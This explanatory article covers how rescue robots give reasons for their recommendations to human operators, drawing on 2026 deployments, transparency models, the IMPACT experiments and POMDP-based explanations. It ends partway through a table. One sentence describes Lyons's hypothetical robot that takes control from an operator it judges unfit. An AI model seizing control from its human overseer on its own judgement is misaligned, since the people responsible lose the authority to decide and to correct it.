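# How rescue robots explain their recommendations to human operators

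## Robots as advisers to rescue teams

Rescue robots go where a disaster has made it dangerous or impossible for people to go, such as into a burning building, a gap between fallen slabs or a cloud of leaking gas. They may fly, walk, crawl or run on tracks. In almost all cases, a person steers the robot or sets its route, and people look at the data it sends back and decide what to do. In laboratories and a few large trials, software also uses the sensor readings to recommend what the rescuers should do next. The operator is the person who receives this recommendation and decides whether to accept it, and may be a robot supervisor, a team leader or an incident commander (the officer in charge of the whole response).

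The operator usually cannot see what the robot's sensors register, and may have a minute or less to decide. If the robot gives no reasons, the operator can only follow its recommendation or ignore it. Reasons would help, but they take time to read, and a well-worded explanation can make bad advice look good.

In a hypothetical case, a fire crew sends a robot with a gas sensor and a camera into a warehouse where chlorine may be leaking and a worker is missing. The robot sends the team leader, who is waiting outside, a picture of a casualty in the pump room. It recommends that the crew put on chemical suits and enter by the loading dock rather than the main corridor. The corridor is shorter, and suiting up takes minutes that the casualty may not have, but chlorine injures the lungs of anyone who breathes enough of it, including rescuers. The team leader has to decide whether to follow the recommendation.

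### Data, assessments and recommended actions

A robot may send back data, an assessment or a recommended action, and people who write about rescue robots often don't distinguish between them. Data are readings and pictures, such as the chlorine concentration at one spot in the corridor. An assessment is a conclusion about the situation, such as "this room is safe". A recommended action is a proposal for what people should do, such as "wear the suits and use the dock".

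Each step from data to action adds assumptions that the operator cannot see in the result. "This room is safe" depends on a threshold for safety, a working sensor and air that has not changed since the robot passed through. "Use the dock" depends on all of these and on a judgement about how long the casualty can be made to wait to protect the crew.

### What rescue robots did in 2026

Most robots at real emergencies in 2026 supplied data. In May, a storage tank at an aerospace company in Garden Grove, California, overheated and began venting toxic, highly flammable chemicals, forcing more than 50,000 residents to leave. US Navy firefighters brought a Thermite RS-1 firefighting robot. Smith (2026), in *Navy Region Southwest Team Supports Civilian First Responders*, reports that it stayed in the hot zone, the dangerous area around the source, from 24 to 27 May. It sampled air, scouted, fought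 fire and helped with decontamination, and its laser scanner sent mapping data to the incident command team in real time. A firefighter operated the robot, and the commanders made the decisions.

Graz University of Technology has built a four-legged robot for almost exactly the warehouse situation. According to Tomorrow's World Today's *Emergency Robot Detects Toxins Before Firefighters Enter a Building*, the robot is remote-controlled, carries standard fire-service gas meters, and can send measurements and pictures while the crew is still putting on its gear. The officers interpret this information themselves.

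A search in Venezuela shows how people turn a robot's data into an assessment. After two earthquakes on 24 June, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University took snake robots to the coastal city of La Guaira. These robots are chains of jointed segments with a camera at the front, thin enough to pass through gaps in rubble. Carnegie Mellon University's *Snake Robots Support Earthquake Search and Rescue in Venezuela* describes how one researcher drove the robot from a distance while rescue workers and civilians watched the pictures. In one building, dogs had detected no survivors, but infrared cameras had indicated that someone might be there. Chaco Prensa's *Así son los robots serpiente que se usan para buscar sobrevivientes* (2026) reports that the robot went 4.5 to 6 metres into an opening and ruled out anyone there, living or dead. The robot itself only supplied pictures of a cavity. The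 people watching concluded that it was empty, and they had to judge how much they could conclude from a single forward camera. The team found no survivors in its three days there, but it helped the crews to know where nobody was trapped.

Using AI to turn wildfire data into assessments is still experimental. US agencies fly drones with infrared cameras to map fire perimeters and find hotspots. Phinehas Lampman, a University of Idaho researcher and former wildland firefighter, has trained models on drone images of a deliberately lit grass fire to predict how fast the flames would spread. The models did well over short periods in that one experiment. According to Mother Jones, however, fire managers have no AI system they can rely on to predict a wildfire's movement. The developers of Kashif, a Dubai drone, want to map a burning building, its fire source and its gas levels so that crews can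 find the safest route. Gulf News' *New federal authority plans AI ambassadors and smarter firefighting tools* describes the project as a proof of concept that has yet to be evaluated or piloted.

The closest example to robots giving advice comes from the final of the Triage Challenge, a competition in sorting casualties by how urgently they need care. DARPA, the US defence research agency, held it in November 2026 at a training ground in Texas, with actors and manikins as casualties. The winning team, RoboScout from the University of Maryland, sent drones over open ground and robot dogs into buildings. The dogs estimated pulse from tiny colour changes in the face, and breathing from chest movement. Software then inferred each casualty's triage status and evacuation priority, and coloured pins appeared on a map on the medics' tablets (Herschbach, 2026, *UMD’s Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA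 Triage*). A pin that ranks one casualty above another is also an implicit recommendation about whom to evacuate first.

The medics still chose whom to treat or evacuate first. Infobae's *Un equipo universitario ganó USD 1,5 millones con perros robot y drones* (2026) adds that the team drove its machines by hand for almost 40 per cent of each run. According to the same article, RoboScout and its medics found every casualty, while medics working without the technology found about half. This result measures only how many casualties they found, so it leaves open whether medics chose better with the evacuation priorities than they would have with the same map alone. UA.News' *Zespół z Maryland wygrał 1,5 mln dolarów w konkursie DARPA* reports that DARPA's programme manager, Jeremy Pamplin, wants the models checked on data from real trauma patients because the teams trained them mainly in simulated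 conditions. A RoboScout engineer also warns in University of Maryland's *Robot-Assisted Triage* that robots will miss an unusual case if nothing like it was in the training data.

Frering, Eder and colleagues (2022), in *Enabling and Assessing Trust when Cooperating with Robots in Disaster Response (EASIER)*, wrote that crews in the field mainly used fully remote-operated robots with limited skills, because automated skills fell far short of human performance and emergency forces did not accept full autonomy. The first reason has weakened since then if robots can now cover about 60 per cent of a staged disaster without an operator controlling them. People still have the authority to decide, so the quality of the robots' advice and of the reasons given for it matters.

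Advising an operator differs from directing evacuees. Office workers being led to an exit by a robot have no training for the emergency and probably no plan of the building, and their choice is mostly whether to follow. The team leader at the warehouse has training, a radio, other sources of information, the authority to refuse, and a crew who will bear the consequences. Researchers have run evacuation experiments with guide robots, but how bystanders respond to these robots is weak evidence of how a fire officer would respond to a recommendation.

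### Why the operator cannot simply check

The team leader would find it hard to judge the robot's recommendation from the evidence available. The leader is outside, and going in to measure the gas would mean taking the risk that the robot was there to remove. The camera shows the casualty and a strip of floor, but nothing behind the robot. The floor plan may predate the last change of shelving. The gas reading from the corridor may be several minutes old, and the air moves, so the level may have changed since.

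Meanwhile the team leader must also deal with the crew's air supply, the ambulance, and neighbours who want to know whether to leave. Frering and colleagues consider disaster response so demanding that they look for ways to measure an operator's trust without asking questions during the mission. An operator that busy would also have no time to audit the robot's sensor log carefully.

A poor radio link can also limit what a team leader has to go on. If the picture freezes after a recommendation arrives, the leader must judge the advice on whatever came through before. After returning from Venezuela, the Carnegie Mellon team ranked communications and power high among the factors that decide success, and it also had equipment failures. Gulf News reports that the designers of Athar, a rescue system shown in Dubai alongside Kashif, plan for weak connections, and that each of its small drones and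 rovers can relay signals for the others.

The team leader can still check the robot's recommendation, perhaps by asking for one more reading from the corridor or having the robot turn its camera. There is time for one or two such requests, and a good explanation would help the leader choose the ones that matter.

### How commanders decide under pressure

Operators bring their own judgement of the situation to the robot's advice. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about hard decisions and found that they seldom compared options side by side. Instead, the commanders used what Klein called recognition-primed decision making. Roughly, a commander recognises the situation as a familiar kind, and so knows what goal to pursue, which cues to watch, what to expect next and what action is typical. The commander then imagines carrying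 out that action and, if it works, orders it. If the commander foresees a problem, they modify the action, and they consider another option only if they can't fix the first. When events don't match the commander's expectations, they reassess what kind of situation they are in.

Lampman told the University of Idaho that most incident commanders rely on "their vast experience" to assess and predict a wildfire, according to Mother Jones.

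In the warehouse, the team leader probably planned to use the main corridor before the robot recommended the dock, so the recommendation contradicts that plan. A high chlorine reading halfway along the corridor might fit the way the team leader is thinking, because it changes the kind of situation, but a ranking of routes by score would not. Experienced commanders can also catch what the robot misses. A commander who has worked a chlorine leak knows that the gas is heavier than air and collects in low places, and may ask whether the loading dock is below ground level. Software with no entry for the dock's height could not have accounted for this risk.

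### Situation awareness, transparency and explanation

The team leader lacks situation awareness, which the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley defined as perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next. At the warehouse, this means knowing that there is chlorine in the corridor, understanding that the crew's usual gear is inadequate, and estimating when the gas will reach the pump room. An operator can do the first without the other two, as people watching a video feed usually do.

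Transparency is how far the interface lets the operator see the robot's aims, reasoning and expected results. It is a property of the whole display, which the operator can consult at any time. Designers often sort the display's contents by the three levels of disclosure in the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. An explanation is narrower, covering only what the robot says or shows about why it recommends one action over another, such as choosing the dock rather than the corridor. A screen full of live gas readings, battery levels and planned paths may be highly transparent without explaining that choice. The robot can also explain the choice in one sentence while the rest of its workings stay hidden.

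### Accepting and rejecting advice

A recommendation is right if following it would turn out better than what the operator would have done without it, and wrong if not. The operator can accept or reject either kind, which gives four cases.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct acceptance: the crew goes in suited, by the dock, and avoids the gas | Underreliance: the crew takes the corridor and walks into chlorine |
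| **Advice is wrong** | Overreliance: the sensor was faulty, and the casualty waits for nothing | Correct rejection: the team leader spots the fault and sends the crew straight in |

Older papers call overreliance "misuse" and underreliance "disuse". One error usually does more harm than the other, but which one depends on the case. Real advice also comes in parts, so a team leader can accept the recommendation about the suits and reject the one about the dock.

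Many studies report compliance, the share of the robot's recommendations that the operator follows, right or wrong. Compliance adds up the left-hand column of the table, so it mixes a success with an error. Let *p* be the share of recommendations that are right, *a* the share of right ones that the operator accepts, and *b* the share of wrong ones that the operator accepts. Then

compliance = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

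correct decisions = *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)

When an operator accepts more of a robot's wrong advice, compliance (the share of recommendations accepted) rises and the share of correct decisions falls. If 80 of 100 recommendations are right, an operator who accepts those 80 and rejects the other 20 has a compliance of 80 per cent and decides correctly all 100 times. An operator who accepts 60 of the right recommendations and all 20 of the wrong ones has the same compliance but decides correctly only 60 times.

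The same arithmetic applies when an experimenter adds explanations and compliance goes up. Say a robot makes 100 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and without explanations an operator accepts 70 right ones and 10 wrong ones. The operator has made 80 correct decisions, because rejecting the other 10 wrong recommendations was also correct. With explanations, compliance rises from 80 to 90 per cent. The operator now makes 90 correct decisions if the ten extra acceptances were all of right advice, but only 70 if they were all of wrong advice. The experimenter therefore has to know which recommendations were wrong to tell whether the explanations helped or did harm.

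Frering and colleagues hope that transparency will increase the operator's trust, which is a sensible aim where trust is too low. But operators need calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the robot is in the case at hand. An operator who knows that the robot is right 80 times in 100, and therefore always accepts its recommendations, has trust that fits the average but still makes 20 mistakes. To do better, the operator needs some sign that a particular recommendation, made with a particular sensor in a particular corridor, is one of the 20 wrong ones.

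Real incidents seldom reveal whether a robot's advice was right. If a crew enters a building by the dock instead of a corridor and comes out unharmed, no one learns what would have happened in the corridor. In a simulation, the experimenter knows the right answer and can plant wrong advice. If a study includes no wrong advice, an operator who accepts every recommendation without reading it will get a perfect score.

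## What a recommendation should tell the operator

An operator needs some way to tell a robot's good advice from its bad advice. If the robot says only "Use the dock," the team leader at the warehouse has nothing to compare with what they already know. The robot could add the gas reading and its age, the time each route would take, the alternatives it considered and much else, but the leader may have time for only two sentences. Researchers have mostly approached this problem by sorting the possible information into levels and measuring how well people decide as a display shows more levels.

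### The three levels of the SAT model

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, sets out the SAT model, which is based on Endsley's three parts of situation awareness (perceiving, understanding and projecting). The model describes what an agent would have to disclose to support each part. An agent here is a robot or planning software that chooses actions towards a goal.

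Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and recommended action. Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it considered, such as limited fuel, impassable ground, risks and the trade-offs between alternatives. Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, including the likelihood of success and the uncertainty in its predictions.

Level 2 matters most when the recommendation looks odd. Suppose planning software proposes sending a distant drone when another is much closer to the target. Chen and colleagues describe a display designed by Kilgore and Voshell in which a larger icon means that a vehicle can arrive sooner, and a more solid one means that its equipment suits the task better. The nearby drone appears as a large, faint icon, so the operator can see that it would arrive first but is poorly equipped for the task.

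Unlike Endsley's levels, the levels of disclosure do not depend on each other. People can hardly project what will happen without first perceiving what is happening, but a display can show a projected outcome without any reasoning. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator short of time may need only levels 1 and 3. At the warehouse, that might be "Use the dock. The crew will reach the casualty in nine minutes without crossing the gas." The message is quick to read, but the leader cannot check it because it leaves out the gas reading that the prediction depends on. In *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's defence research organisation, Bhaskara (2017) noted that nobody had tested Chen and colleagues' suggestion.

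Chen and colleagues aimed for calibrated trust, and did not expect more transparency to always increase trust. If a display shows that the robot's sensor is unreliable, the operator should trust the robot less.

Researchers who reviewed the work on how to show uncertainty found it inconsistent. Single probabilities are easy to misread. For example, a rise in the probability of success from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small, but the odds go from 19:1 to 99:1. They suggested showing ranges instead, and pictures where the operator only has to compare one uncertainty with another.

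A display can also show how reliable each piece of information behind the advice is. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which a scheduling aid used colours to do this. Green marked a fully reliable source, yellow a partly reliable one and red a poor one, based on factors such as sensor quality and the age of the information. When the task became demanding, performance fell less among participants who had the colours than among those who had the aid without them. A rescue robot could turn the corridor's gas reading yellow once the reading is a few minutes old.

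### The warehouse recommendation at each level

The table shows the warehouse recommendation at each level, with invented figures. Uncertainty has its own row because many experimenters add it as a separate step.

| Level | What the robot's message could contain | What the team leader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1: plan | "Casualty in the pump room. Put on chemical suits and enter by the loading dock." | Follow it, or keep to the original plan |
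| 2: reasons | "Chlorine at 30 parts per million halfway along the main corridor. None measured between the dock door and the pump room." | Compare the reasons with what the crew knows about the building and the gas |
| 3: projection | "By the dock, in suits: nine minutes to the casualty. By the corridor, without suits: four minutes, two of them in chlorine." | Weigh the casualty's wait against the danger to the crew |
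| Uncertainty | "The corridor reading is six minutes old. The robot has not measured the air at floor level in the dock and assumes it is clear." | Ask for one of those readings before deciding |

The first row gives the leader two plans to choose between but no evidence for either. The second probably best suits a commander who decides by recognizing familiar situations, and it lets the commander correct the robot's reasoning. A leader who knows that the dock is below ground will notice that the robot has treated it as safe, and can see from the last row that it did so because it never measured the air near the floor.

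Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency and Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, describe another way for the operator to use level 2. If an agent lists three constraints behind its plan, and the operator knows from an intelligence report that the third doesn't matter, the operator can tell the agent to ignore it and plan again. Without the list, the operator might never realise that an unimportant constraint had made the plan worse. At the warehouse, the robot might have ruled out a third route because of a locked steel door that the crew can cut through in a minute with a saw.

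The third row shows the delay, which the robot's reasons leave out. "There is chlorine in the corridor" seems to settle the choice if the leader doesn't know that the safer route delays the casualty's rescue by five minutes. The leader may still choose the dock after seeing the delay.

### What the robot knows about the people

All four rows describe the building, the gas and the plan. The recommendation also depends on assumptions about people, such as how many of the crew have suits and how much air they have left. The researcher Joseph Lyons included both kinds of information in a 2013 model.

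As Bhaskara explains, Lyons called the first kind robot-to-human transparency and divided it into four parts. The operator should know what the robot is for (the intentional model), what it is trying to do now and how well it can do it (the task model), how it reaches its decisions (the analytical model), and how it senses its surroundings (the environmental model). In one of Lyons's examples, which is close to rescue work, a robot combines satellite images with data from ground sensors to find places that may need emergency help. If the operator knows this and then learns that the ground sensors have failed or been tampered with, they know to doubt the robot's conclusions.

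The SAT model covers most of this, though Lyons put more weight on general knowledge of the robot's purpose and design. An operator could learn much of that in training. A team leader who already knows that the robot's gas sensor responds slowly in the cold doesn't need to be told during a rescue.

Lyons's second kind of transparency, robot-of-human transparency, is what the robot discloses about how it understands the people it works with. The teamwork model covers who is responsible for which task and how much the robot may do on its own. The human state model covers the operator's condition, such as stress or fatigue. Lyons imagined a robot that detects an exhausted operator and raises an alert, recommends taking on more of the work itself, or takes control if the operator's condition makes the situation unsafe.

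For the warehouse, robot-of-human transparency could be as simple as "Plan assumes four suits and 20 minutes of air per person. Waiting for the team leader's decision." If the crew has only two suits, the leader can see that the plan won't work, even though every gas reading is right. The leader also knows from the last sentence that the robot will not act until they reply. A message about the leader's own stress would be harder to justify, since the robot would have to infer it from indirect signs and the leader would have to read the message while under stress.

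Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues later extended the SAT model in the same direction to include bidirectional transparency, in which the agent and the human each tell the other what they are doing and why. Their example is a simulated robot mule that carries supplies for an infantry squad. Its display showed the robot's interpretation of what the soldiers around it were doing, so they could notice mistakes. The team planned to add controls for changing the robot's priorities.

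The evidence for Lyons's additions is thin. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experimental studies of transparency, only one of which used his model, in a self-driving car. Eight used the SAT model, and the best known of these come from IMPACT, a military project.

### The IMPACT experiments

IMPACT was a US Department of Defense project to let one person manage a mixed team of unmanned aircraft, boats and ground vehicles. In the experiments, a participant at a computer defends a simulated military base. For each mission, software recommends a Plan A and offers a Plan B as its second choice. The participant picks one, taking into account the vehicles' speed, sensors and capabilities. The participant also receives intelligence messages before the mission, not all of them relevant.

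Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, gave each participant a block of eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. At the first level, the display showed the basic plans. The second level added the software's reasons, in a text box and in a wheel-shaped graphic whose wedges showed how factors such as speed and coverage had affected the choice. The third level also showed uncertainty, by making a wedge or vehicle icon transparent and adding a line of text that described the uncertainty, for example that fog might affect a vehicle's speed.

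Plan A was the wrong choice in three of every eight missions. In those missions, the software had calculated correctly but lacked information that the participant had learned elsewhere, such as the commander's intent. The experiment could therefore measure separately how well participants accepted Plan A when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong.

When the display gave reasons as well as plans, participants in Bhaskara's study accepted 87 per cent of the right recommendations and rejected 67 per cent of the wrong ones, respectively 11 and 12 percentage points more than with plans alone. Adding uncertainty raised acceptance of right recommendations only to 89 per cent, but rejection of wrong ones to 81 per cent. The first two columns of the table use these figures, and the last two follow from the formulas for compliance and correct decisions, with five-eighths of the recommendations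 right.

| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Compliance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 64% | 68% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 63% | 86% |

Correct decisions rose by about 18 percentage points while compliance hardly changed, so measuring compliance alone would have missed the benefit. With the plans alone, participants did only a little better than if they had always chosen Plan A, which would have been right in 62.5 per cent of missions.

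The line about uncertainty seems more likely to have helped participants see which recommendations to question, by naming a particular doubt, than to have simply made them suspicious of the software. Suspicious participants should have rejected more correct advice as well as more wrong advice, but acceptance of correct advice did not fall.

The participants' workload and response time did not rise with transparency. They trusted the software's recommendations more with the fullest display than with the plans alone.

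These results are encouraging for rescue robots, but Mercado and colleagues tested an easy kind of error to catch. Participants already had the fact that made Plan A wrong and only had to notice that it conflicted with the software's reasons. The team leader is in the same position if they know that the dock is below ground. But if the robot's gas sensor is faulty, its reasons will look just as good and may not conflict with anything the leader knows. Bhaskara notes that the supporting information on the display was always accurate, so the experiment didn't test how people respond to false reasons. Participants also had good reason to stay alert because three in every eight plans were wrong, which may not be true for an operator whose robot is wrong once in fifty missions.

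Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency*, redesigned the interface and separated the projected outcome from its uncertainty. All versions of the display gave reasons. The second added the expected success of each plan, and the third also added the uncertainties and the assumptions the software had made in order to proceed. One message listed the length of a search as uncertain and gave the assumption that the missing man would be found quickly. This wording is useful in a rescue because an operator can often judge an assumption more easily than a probability. As the display disclosed more, participants did better and relied more on its key parts, although they seemed to find it less usable when it included the uncertainty.

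*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) reports the follow-up experiment, in which 53 students each faced 24 missions. They again chose between two plans, and the software's preferred plan was again right in five missions out of eight. Participants made more correct decisions as transparency increased, with no increase in workload, but they took a few seconds longer to respond, which could matter in some emergencies. The follow-up supports the earlier finding about decisions, though it used the same kind of task and came from an overlapping group of researchers.

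Other researchers have found greater drawbacks. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Helldin and colleagues in which operators used an automatic system to classify targets. Operators classified more targets correctly when they had information about the system's uncertainty and the accuracy of its sensors, but they took longer and their workload rose.

### Results by type of task

The wider evidence shows that much depends on the operator's task. Van de Merwe and colleagues searched for experiments published between 2000 and the start of 2021 in fields where mistakes endanger people. From 1,714 search results they kept 17 studies, about half of them military. They sorted these by whether participants responded to proposals, supervised an automated system and stepped in when necessary, or only monitored one.

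| Participant's task | Studies | Decisions and performance | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responding to proposals | 6 | More correct decisions in three studies, no change in one; mixed response times | No change |
| Supervising and intervening | 5 | Mostly better, with one clear exception | Mostly lower, but higher in one study |
| Monitoring only | 6 | Hardly measured | Mixed |

A team leader who receives a recommendation from a rescue robot is responding to a proposal, and the results for correct decisions are most consistent in that situation. None of the six studies found a change in workload. Giving reasons increased response times in one study, reduced them in two and left them unchanged in another, so it can't be assumed to slow people down or speed them up.

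In one of the six studies, airline pilots acted as ground operators who had to find somewhere else to land an aircraft that could not use its planned airport. Software recommended diversions, and the pilots checked whether they were valid. The pilots checked less when the software was more transparent. The display may have already given them the information they needed, or a convincing list of reasons may have made them less careful. Only the second would be dangerous, but the number of checks doesn't show which happened.

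The exception among the supervision studies was an experiment with licensed nuclear operators. In two earlier experiments, the researchers had found that displaying information next to the relevant plant components reduced workload and helped operators respond. In the third, software ran a large part of the plant's start-up, and separate screens showed what it was doing. Operators detected fewer problems with these screens than without them. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators could not watch the plant and the software at once, and that the extra screens drew their attention away. The same could happen to an incident commander if a robot showed its reasons on a second tablet, away from the map the commander was already using.

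Van de Merwe and colleagues concluded that transparency looked promising for people who respond to proposals or supervise, but they also gave reasons for caution. The 17 studies had between 10 and 176 participants each. Twelve used people who were not experts in the task, usually university students or local people. Only four used people whom the reviewers counted as experts. Two of those tested ordinary drivers in experiments on self-driving cars, and the other two tested nuclear operators and airline pilots.

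The choice of measure also affected the results. One team measured situation awareness by asking participants factual questions about what was going on and by having them rate their own awareness. More transparency improved the answers but not the ratings. The reviewers suggest that such ratings may measure confidence more than awareness.

### Do the reviews agree?

Reviewers agree that transparency can help, but they disagree about whether it helps on average. Bhaskara, who had only five experiments to review in 2017, found that adding an agent's reasons often improved performance, but adding still more information sometimes made it worse. Van de Merwe and colleagues had more studies and were more positive, but they could compare only the direction of the results because many studies reported their statistics too poorly to combine.

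Rajabiyazdi's University of Toronto thesis, *The Effects of Automation Transparency on Human Performance* (2023), includes meta-analyses, which pool the measured effects of several studies to estimate their average size and how consistent they are. One of these pooled ten studies of task performance, and she could not conclude from it that transparency improves performance on average in studies of this kind.

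Her result counts against the general claim that disclosing more makes operators perform better, but it doesn't show that transparency has no effect. An average across quite different tasks and displays can be too uncertain to distinguish from zero even if some of the displays work well. A designer who wants to rely on the IMPACT results needs to show that the new task resembles the one in those experiments.

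Experiments since then have tended to favour transparency. Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) found that people using a more transparent decision aid relied on it more accurately, made correct decisions faster and reported lower workload. Showing the aid's confidence in each recommendation had no net effect, because people rejected more of its low-confidence advice, right or wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite reviews and meta-analyses that link transparency to more accurate decisions with no increase in time or workload. The reviewers therefore still disagree about the average effect, partly because they disagree about which experiments should be grouped together.

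### Which information makes the difference?

The designer of a rescue robot could not use even a positive average to decide which sentence to put first, because all 17 studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed added information cumulatively, so each fuller display contained everything in the previous one. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, for example, participants saw uncertainty only when they also saw the reasons. The 14-point gain in correct rejection is therefore the effect of adding uncertainty for someone who already has the reasons. It might have been larger or smaller for someone who had only the plan.

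This matters at the warehouse because the robot may be able to send only one sentence to support its recommendation. A cumulative experiment cannot show whether that sentence should be "chlorine in the corridor" or "the corridor reading is six minutes old", because no participant sees the second without the first.

Researchers also put different things at the same level. In their 2014 report, Chen and colleagues themselves list an agent's history of past performance under both level 2 and level 3. Bhaskara compared five sets of experiments. The displays in all five began with a basic plan or basic information and then added some form of reasoning, but they differed after that.

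| Experiment | Added after the reasons |
|---|---|
| Unmanned vehicles, Mercado and colleagues | Uncertainty |
| Unmanned vehicles, Stowers and colleagues (2016) | Projected success, then uncertainty |
| Robot that accompanies a squad | Predicted outcome, then uncertainty |
| Route for a team of soldiers | Predicted use of resources |
| Route for a convoy | Time at which the software received its information |

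If "high transparency" means showing uncertainty in one experiment and predicted fuel use in another, a reviewer who compares the two is comparing different kinds of information. Van de Merwe and colleagues note that an earlier review made this criticism of research on the SAT model. These differences in definition may explain some of the conflicting results.

In the squad experiment, participants watched for threats while keeping track of what the robot mule was doing. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues report that participants understood the robot's reasoning better when the display also showed its predicted outcomes than when it stopped at the reasons. So information from level 3 improved the kind of awareness that level 2 is supposed to support. This is plausible, because knowing what a robot expects to happen can help a person work out why it chose an action. Designers therefore can't assume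 that each level of disclosure supports only the matching level of awareness.

Information about uncertainty brought no further benefit in the squad experiment, although it had helped participants in IMPACT to reject wrong advice. This may be because the squad robot made no recommendation for participants to accept or reject, so they had less use for a warning that it might be mistaken.

The convoy experiment gives reason for caution about the last row of the warehouse table. Software recommended a change of route, and the second version of the display added a reason, such as dense fog in the area. Participants who saw the reason accepted fewer wrong recommendations. The third version also showed how long ago the software had received the report, and the benefit disappeared. Bhaskara thinks the extra information may have encouraged complacency. Another possibility is that participants did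 not know what to make of the report's age, because the display did not indicate whether it mattered. "Reading six minutes old" could leave the team leader equally unsure. Adding "the gas may have spread towards the pump room" would at least explain why the age is relevant.

An experiment could separate these effects by showing or hiding each item independently. Adding a reason, a projected outcome and a statement of uncertainty to the plan in every combination, including none, gives eight possible displays. Experiments that add items cumulatively usually test three or four. The others include the plan with only its projected outcome, which Chen and colleagues suggested for urgent decisions, and the plan with only its main uncertainty. For rescue work, the participants should be fire officers with a minute to decide, and the wrong recommendations should include some caused by faulty sensors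 and some that conflict with what the officers already know.

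## Deriving reasons from the robot's decision model

A designer can write a few messages for the warehouse by hand, but a robot in a real building has to produce its own in situations nobody planned for. If the robot calculates its recommendations, software can derive the reasons from the same calculation. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, did this for a robot that plans with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), and tested whether the resulting explanations helped people decide.

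### What a POMDP contains

A POMDP is a model for choosing actions when some of the facts are hidden. The warehouse robot's chlorine sensor is usually right but not always, so the robot uses the reading to estimate how likely it is that there is chlorine on a route. It then compares the possible actions by their likely outcomes and how bad those outcomes would be.

Formally, a POMDP is a list of six parts, ⟨*S*, *A*, *P*, Ω, *O*, *R*⟩:

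- *S* is the set of states, the ways the world could be, such as "chlorine on the dock route" and "no chlorine on the dock route".
- *A* is the set of actions, such as recommending suits or recommending no suits.
- *P* gives the transition probabilities. *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′, for example one in which a firefighter is hurt.
- Ω is the set of observations, the readings that the robot's sensors could return.
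- *O* gives the observation probabilities. *O*(ω | *s*′, *a*) is the chance of reading ω if the robot has taken action *a* and the state is now *s*′.
- *R* is the reward, a number for how good or bad each state is.

Since the robot doesn't know the true state, it keeps a probability for each possible one. These probabilities together are its belief, *b*. After an action and a reading, it updates the belief:

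*b*′(*s*′) = *O*(ω | *s*′, *a*) × Σₛ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*) ÷ Pr(ω | *b*, *a*)

The sum updates the old belief to account for the effects of the action. Multiplying by *O* gives more weight to the states in which the reading was likely, and the division makes the new probabilities add up to one. The robot then picks the action with the highest expected reward. Wang and colleagues' robot does this by simulating a limited number of steps ahead from its current belief, which is easier than working out the best action for every possible belief in advance.

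The designer chooses the robot's rewards. In Wang and colleagues' model, the robot earns reward when its human teammate has searched every building and is in good health, and loses reward as time passes. If the designer gave health less weight, the same software would send the teammate into more dangerous places to finish sooner.

### Why the robot recommends suits after a negative reading

At the warehouse, the robot detected chlorine in the main corridor and none on the dock route, yet it recommended that the crew wear suits and use the dock. The team leader may wonder why the crew should spend time suiting up. A small calculation with invented numbers shows why.

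Say the chance of chlorine on the dock route was 0.30 before the robot measured the air. The sensor detects chlorine 90 per cent of the time when it is there, and gives a false alarm 10 per cent of the time when it isn't. The chance of chlorine after a negative reading is then

Pr(gas | negative) = (0.30 × 0.10) ÷ (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.03 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 0.045

or 1 in 22. Putting on suits costs five minutes. The designer has counted each minute of delay as a loss of 1 and unprotected exposure to chlorine as a loss of 150. If the suits protect the crew completely, the expected losses are

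with suits: 5

without suits: 0.045 × 150 ≈ 6.8

The robot therefore recommends suits. "I am 95% sure there is no gas" would accurately report its belief, but most people would take it as a reason to leave the suits behind. In the robot's model, breathing chlorine is 30 times as bad as the delay, so suits are worth wearing whenever the chance of gas is above 1 in 30, and here it is 1 in 22.

A team leader needs to hear the stakes, not just the percentage, to be able to disagree with them. The robot would recommend going in without suits if exposure counted as a loss of less than 110, or if the leader thought the casualty was in enough danger for the five minutes to count as seven.

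A POMDP can also include "measure again" among the actions. Suppose another reading takes one minute and its errors have nothing to do with the errors of the first. A second negative reading would reduce the chance of chlorine to 1 in 190 and the expected loss without suits to 0.8, so the crew could go straight in. A positive one would mean wearing suits. The second reading has a 19 in 22 chance of being negative, so the expected loss from measuring again is

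1 + (19/22 × 0.8) + (3/22 × 5) ≈ 2.4

This is less than half the loss from suiting up at once, so a robot with this third option would recommend waiting a minute. But if the chlorine is lying on the floor below the sensor, the sensor will miss it both times. The second reading would add little information, and the robot would be wrong to treat it as independent of the first.

### Turning each part into a sentence

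Wang and colleagues wrote a template, a sentence with gaps, for each part of the model. The robot fills the gaps from its current belief. *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) gives the calculation behind each template. The table applies their method to the dock route.

| Part of the model | What the software looks up or calculates | Resulting sentence |
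|---|---|---|
| Action | The action with the highest expected reward | "Wear suits." |
| State | The belief that the route is free of gas | "I am 95% confident that there is no chlorine on the dock route." |
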